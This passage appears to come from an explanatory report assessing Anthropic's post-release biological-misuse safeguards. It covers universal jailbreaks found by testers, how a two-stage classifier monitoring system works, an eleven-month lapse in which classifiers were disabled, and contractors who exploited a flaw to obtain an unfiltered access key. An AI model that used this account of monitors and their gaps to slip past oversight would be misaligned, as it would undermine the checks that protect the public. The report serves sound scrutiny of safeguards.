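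Bounty hunters and outside testers privately found universal jailbreaks. Most appeared to make the model less capable, and Anthropic had repaired all but the latest, though the repairs took longer than it had hoped. If someone had published one of these jailbreaks, attackers might have had access for longer than Anthropic had estimated. The company had also put less emphasis on reviewing conversations after the fact, because this had not produced enough information it could act on. That weakens one reply to the objection about short access, at least for Anthropic.

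Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later system that is stronger and needs less computation. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which examines both the questions and the answers. The system adds about 1% to the computation required. It had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach Anthropic had tested, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

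In the biggest known failure, Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for eleven months on the platforms its contractors used, so no jailbreak was needed. According to The Next Web, a setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Contractors there had access every day, instead of one day in five to ten. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected periods with its classifiers off to be rare, but worse than periods with a public jailbreak.

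In a smaller incident, an outsider told Anthropic in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it for work outside their assignments. The key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks, which is longer than the total access in the eight-week example. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had relied on someone outside the company to notice it.

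Commentators disagreed about how to interpret these disclosures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the technology blog ai.rud.is, described the revised rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall, provided that the company had not left out the worst problems, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed.

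Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations to misuse its models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. These cases show that Anthropic's monitoring can work on real users, but not how many people it missed. The monitoring is more likely to have missed people who needed only a few answers.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards, so outsiders know much less about how well OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's defences have worked since release.
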